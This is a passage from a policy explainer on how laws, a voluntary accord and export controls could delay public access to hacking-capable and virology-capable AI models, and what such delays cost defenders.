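Governments could lengthen the buffer by requiring developers to wait. Bills pending in the US Congress in December 2026 include proposals for government evaluation of advanced models and for approval before release. Evaluation delays a release only if someone can act on the results, but it can also give defenders earlier warning. An approval requirement could delay public access until a developer has shown that its safeguards work.

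Both could apply to hosted models, which a regulator can order a company to withdraw. To cover open weights, a law would have to treat publication as a release and apply before the weights were published. A US law could also require a foreign company to get approval before selling access to US customers. But it couldn't stop Moonshot or Z.ai from publishing weights in China, and Americans could probably still obtain copies.

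The White House accord with AI companies is voluntary, so it depends on its signatories keeping their promises. It might delay the release of their hosted models, and of their open weights if they agreed to that, but it doesn't bind other developers.

The US government can also act without a new law. In June, its export controls on Claude Fable 5, a hosted model, took effect immediately and removed it from the whole market. The government could in principle use a similar order to stop a US company from publishing weights, because foreigners could download them. Such an order might not survive in court, since judges helped to overturn earlier restrictions on encryption software.

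Chinese rules could have a greater effect on open weights, because Chinese developers publish the most capable ones. If China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools cover published weights, they could delay the next GLM or Kimi model, which no US law can do.

| Measure | Hosted models | Open weights | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval before release (proposed) | Yes | If the law covers publication | Only when they serve US customers |
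| White House accord (voluntary) | Those of companies that sign | If signatories agree to it | Only if they sign |
| US export controls | Yes, as in June 2026 | Possibly, for US developers | No direct power to stop publication abroad |
| Chinese export controls (draft) | If the final rules cover them | If the final rules cover them | Developers in China |
| Ban on publishing expert-level virology models (proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues) | No | Yes | In countries that join |

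The measure in the final row would delay mass access to a dangerous biological capability the most, but it requires rival governments to agree. Until they do, the country with the weakest rules can determine when the public gets open weights.

### What does waiting cost?

Delay gives power to whoever decides which models people may use. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that enforcing nonproliferation would require the government to license AI developers and keep controlling what they can publish. New technologies would then give officials reasons to ask for more control. They think a restriction is harder to justify if it acts before any harm has occurred, burdens people who wouldn't cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. An approval requirement passed by Congress could have the first two features, while an emergency order could have all three.

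Kapoor and Narayanan are more comfortable with voluntary evaluation before release, which they think could give defenders useful time. They admit that their preferred alternative, strengthening hospitals, schools and power companies, is difficult because it requires money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. A president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies, which makes restrictions tempting even where preparation would work better.

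Waiting also keeps useful tools from defenders. On 21 August 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have the model scan their code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that these customers receive the findings but can't use the model directly. This compromise is sensible because it helps companies repair their software without giving attackers a general hacking tool. But it came more than four months after Glasswing began, and perhaps only a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3. These businesses could use weaker models in the meantime.

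Vetted access can be restrictive too. Anthropic now offers security teams three levels. In a test of 50 simulated attack tasks, the safeguards for the basic defensive level blocked 46. Those for the next level, which is for authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, blocked none. A hospital that wanted to test whether an attacker could break into its network would need the higher level, or would need to hire a company that had it.

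Whether the benefits of a delay outweigh these drawbacks depends on how defenders use the extra time. In the software estimate, suppose developers release a patch after 14 days and open weights would otherwise arrive after four months. Delaying the weights by another 30 days cuts the share of systems still exposed from 18% to 11% if every system eventually gets the patch, but only from 79% to 77% if just 26% of systems ever get it.
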